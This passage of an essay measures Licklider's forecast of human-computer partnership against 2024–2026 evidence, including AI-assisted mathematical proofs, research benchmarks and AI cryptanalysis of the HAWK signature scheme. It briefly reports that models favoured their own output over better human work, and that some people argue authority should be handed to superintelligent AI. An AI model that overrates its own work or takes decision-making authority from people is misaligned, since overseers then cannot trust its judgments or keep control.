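Far fewer experiments support the second figure than the first. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so about seven in eight could show that AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI. Leaving out that test made sense when AI could not do the job by itself, but the comparison that now matters most for Licklider's forecast is between AI alone and people working with AI. If an AI did better without a hospital's doctors, a hospital that knew only that its doctors improved with AI could easily miss this.

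*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a job. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The newer result is statistically significant but exploratory. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. The result is still consistent with Licklider's 1960 recommendation that people and computers do different parts of the work.

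AI and people working alone now performed about equally well on tasks that involved creating something, while AI was clearly better at making decisions. Creation tasks are therefore still the first place to look for a successful partnership.

Medicine shows why an average is a poor guide to any particular job. Doctors read scans, question patients, choose treatments and write notes. The results in *AutoAnalysis* varied widely, and almost all of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Accuracy is also a crude measure for a hospital. According to the 2024 analysis, a radiologist who slightly lowers the average score might still be worth having for catching a few rare but disastrous mistakes. An experiment with a hundred scans would probably include no mistakes of that kind.

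### Brief help with a stated problem

Licklider would have recognised few of these experiments as symbiosis. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and then the person made the final decision, which resembles a consultation more than the quick exchange he wanted. The participants were often crowdworkers or students who had not used the system for long. Cramton and Stephen had spent far longer learning how their engines went wrong, and their success depended on that knowledge.

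Controlled experiments exclude much of what Licklider cared about. To score an answer, an experimenter has to know what a good answer is, so somebody must already have formulated the problem. About 85 per cent of the comparisons in the 2024 analysis involved choosing from options that the experimenters had written. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, because they would have had nothing to compare the team with. Licklider thought some problems could not be formulated without a computer's help, and experiments of this kind cannot include them.

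The experiments are useful evidence about when the interim ends. They suggest that for many well-defined decisions, an organisation whose AI is more accurate than its people is already better off using the AI alone, at least if accuracy is all it wants. The experiments are weaker evidence about Licklider's "main intellectual advances", because those come from exceptional teams and the meta-analyses describe average ones. In 2005, for example, the average freestyle chess team would have been a poor guide to what Cramton and Stephen could do.

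A closer test would give experienced people and AI systems a loosely described problem and several weeks to work on it. Some people would work with an AI, some without, and some AI systems would work alone. Judges who did not know how each piece of work was produced would then assess both the questions chosen and the answers. This would be slow and expensive, and the judges would often disagree, as reviewers of real research do.

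## Which human roles remain in research in 2025 and 2026

Real research is a messier test than an experiment because nobody runs the same project with and without people, but it includes the open problems that experiments leave out. In 1960 Licklider expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work in between. By the end of 2026, AI systems were doing far more than routine work, though people had kept some of these roles much more fully than others.

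### Solving and proving

Mathematics changed fastest. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that no language model had resolved even a "somewhat famous" problem before. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

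On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. The company said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (reported in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

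*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The 372 results therefore represent progress on about 9 per cent of them. Of those results, 63 per cent were full solutions, so the model solved about 234 problems, or about 6 per cent of those it attempted. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

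A single prompt rules out a long conversation, but it can contain a good deal of mathematics, and OpenAI released the prompts for only ten proofs. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or went back and forth with a proof-checking program. That distinction hardly matters for Licklider's forecast, since a proof checker is also a machine, but the hints that people may have put in the prompts matter more.

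In computer science, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm on 23 November for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links of the shortest total length. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result, whereas Licklider had expected people to make the leading contributions and computers to do the tidying.

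Proving the Riemann hypothesis took more human help. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the zeros in the strip where one coordinate runs from 0 to 1 lie on the centre line, at ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude.

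*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge described who did what. He wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might work. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example concerns a method that had already proved an analogous theorem in another part of mathematics. The method depends on making an expression equal zero many times over at the same points, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. The number of links would be the square root of the range of numbers under study, so a sum over the numbers up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge said he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in these later steps.

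Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, because a brilliant mathematician steered it throughout. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, also judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to need its human guide. They are probably right about how this proof came about, but one successful collaboration cannot show whether Claude could have found a proof unaided.

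OpenAI's October release included a partial result on the same problem, but it does not settle the question either. The model proved that no zeros lie beyond 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari described this as something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". But OpenAI said the result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result took far more than three hours of computing. The company could also have given the model more guidance than usual.

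Alpöge's timeline for his proof starts with an idea in that October release and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. Here a mathematician and a machine built on another machine's theorem, whereas Ivan Sutherland had expected a theorem-proving machine to make the mathematician's computer laboratory useless.

### Choosing what to try

Alpöge chose the general direction and Claude chose many of the steps, so the two shared the work of forming hypotheses. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure this skill by itself, using eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The researcher, human or AI, designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so a model could not win just by writing better code.

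Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing for experiments, so it would typically have needed 100 hours of computer time to match a result that took the best expert 230. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model would have matched the best experts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

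This is strong evidence against the idea that choosing experiments is sure to remain a human job. The comparison is also demanding, since the best attempt on each task could come from a different expert. But the 2.3-fold figure compares people with models, so it can't show whether an expert working with Opus would have beaten Opus alone. Jaffe and Sherburn also set the tasks. Outside such a study, a researcher has to decide which question to spend computer time on, and in many fields an experiment takes months and cannot be repeated cheaply.

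### Judging the results

Checking a proof has become largely mechanical. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to establish that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that every step was valid.

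Programs did nearly all the work on the last three. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the library's official statement, and several independently written programs checked the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that another checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

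Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so did Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so Claude helped to test its own proof. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run and that give everyone the same answer.

Experts in Lean and number theory had to vet the formal statement because a checker has no access to what people meant. Suppose someone formalises the conjecture that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, but accidentally requires the number to be even as well. A computer would at once certify that no such number exists, since no number is both odd and even. About 42 per cent of the October results had a complete Lean proof, but according to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had confirmed that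 the formal statements matched the original problems.

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

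On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is especially serious for research by machines alone, because an AI that cannot recognise a better answer cannot tell when to abandon its own. Epoch's test is small, and its staff know what Epoch wants better than any newcomer could. Its results conflict less with TasteVal than they first appear to, because a model can be very good at getting more from each hour of computing and still write a report that obscures the main finding.

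### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at launch. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

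Most projects still fail, so somebody has to find out which ones. Suppose a professional needs 20 hours for a project and two hours to check an AI's version, and redoes every failure from the beginning. For 100 projects, the hours come to:

| AI's success rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | 200 | 1,950 | 2,150 |
| 21% | 200 | 1,580 | 1,780 |
| 41.3% | 200 | 1,174 | 1,374 |

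Without AI, the professional would need 2,000 hours. Using the AI saves time if its success rate is higher than the ratio of checking time to working time, which is 10 per cent here. On these assumptions, the best agent of October 2025 would have wasted its user's time, and the best agent 13 months later would have saved almost a third of the 2,000 hours. The professional would still do most of the work and would be essential for judging the AI's output.

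The index covers the kind of commercial work a client might order from a freelancer, so it is only indirect evidence about research. Unlike a list of solved problems, it measures whether an agent can take a job from a client's brief to a usable result.

### Understanding the answer

Licklider understood the relations in his data as soon as he saw them plotted. Nobody had that experience with the Riemann proof, which runs to about 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously.

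People are using AI to help them understand the proof. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with help from Claude and AI systems from two other companies. The draft rests on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, so it is still far from an explanation. On 25 November, a version of the Lean proof appeared that had been shortened from 17 million lines to 76,000, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too.

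In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks mathematicians could do many new things with the October results once they understood the ideas. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to understand and apply the ideas too. The important question for Licklider's forecast is whether human understanding still helps to produce the next advance. It did at least once in autumn 2026, when Alpöge recognised something useful in OpenAI's release.

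Mathematicians also want a person to answer for each result. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI signed by thousands of mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. He said a language model cannot fill all of these roles. OpenAI now lists itself as the author of its model's papers and Anthropic lists Claude, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each one and to disclose how much of it they understand.

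### Who chose the problems

People chose the problem in nearly every case. Alpöge had secretly hoped to work on the Riemann hypothesis since his student days. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had left open. TasteVal set its own tasks, Epoch drew on its own work, and paying clients wrote the freelance briefs. The models chose many intermediate steps, including some that astonished human experts.

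Mathematicians did not all want the same things, however. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson reports that people on social media widely mocked the sentence, and he asks readers to imagine G. H. Hardy saying it to Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of unexpected theorems. He is right that mathematicians have never needed permission to solve a problem. But the group did identify a change, since a company with an unreleased model can now choose which parts of a field will advance next.

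A proof may also fail to give people what they wanted from the problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need "a new type of mathematics". A correct but unreadable proof would meet the stated goal without serving this larger purpose. Licklider thought instructions to people should include a criterion of success, and here that criterion was much harder to express in Lean than the goal.

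### Handing over decisions

Choosing the steps of a proof gives an AI no authority over people, but in November 2026 leaders of the large AI companies argued publicly about whether AI should ever have such authority. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases humanity should. Axios also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

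Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports his view that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

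Amodei's distinction is reasonable and resembles the one between choosing a purpose and choosing the steps toward it. A driverless car makes life-critical decisions without choosing where its passenger should live. The distinction is harder to maintain when officials depend on an AI for the reasoning behind a decision. A minister who receives a plan too complicated to evaluate still has the authority to reject it, but may have no good grounds for doing so. Machines that dominated only in thinking could weaken human authority in this way even if no government formally gave them any authority.

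### Codebreaking and the military test

Licklider based his 15 years on an Air Force estimate of when machines alone would do much problem solving "of military significance". Codebreaking is an obvious example. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

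Halving a key's bits of strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half, because each additional bit doubles the work. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, while 64 bits would take 2<sup>64</sup>, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 worth of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

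Armed forces rely on digital signatures to authenticate orders and software, so finding a flaw in a signature scheme such as HAWK is a militarily relevant problem. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one. The model also worked with a researcher rather than alone. If the researcher mainly picked the target and checked the answer, though, the model did most of the problem solving. In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind's agents found two weaknesses in an older kind of encryption key, again with guidance from human experts.

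These results come close to the old test but don't meet it, because two or three broken codes are not "much" of the work the estimate covered, which also included tasks such as planning missions. Military and intelligence agencies rarely publish such work, however, so they may have got further than outsiders can tell.

### A short partnership or a long one?

The mathematical results came sooner than almost everyone expected. A week before Alpöge's proof, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution in 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many of them do not update their forecasts often. But Tao had also recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent.

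Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, expects the methods to spread quickly to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. If he is right, researchers could soon lose their part in the thinking in every field where a machine can check its own answers, beginning with AI research.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks mathematics is a special case. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines that hundreds or thousands of people had built over the years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. But AI can now write some of this formal mathematics itself. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in September 2026 Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean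 in 11 days, with limited human guidance. A shortage of formal mathematics is therefore unlikely to protect human researchers for long. The shortage of reliable tests in medicine is a much more serious obstacle, because a new drug still has to be tried on patients.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answer was 2050 and the median superforecaster answer was 2047. Most of them answered before any of that year's famous proofs, so they might give earlier dates now. An AI could also take over the main intellectual advances well before it was better than the best accountants and lawyers.

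Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. For perhaps another 10 to 20 years, though, people went on improving the play of chess machines that could already beat them. Mathematicians might hope to contribute for as long, but chess engines took years to improve as much as AI mathematics did between May and November 2026.
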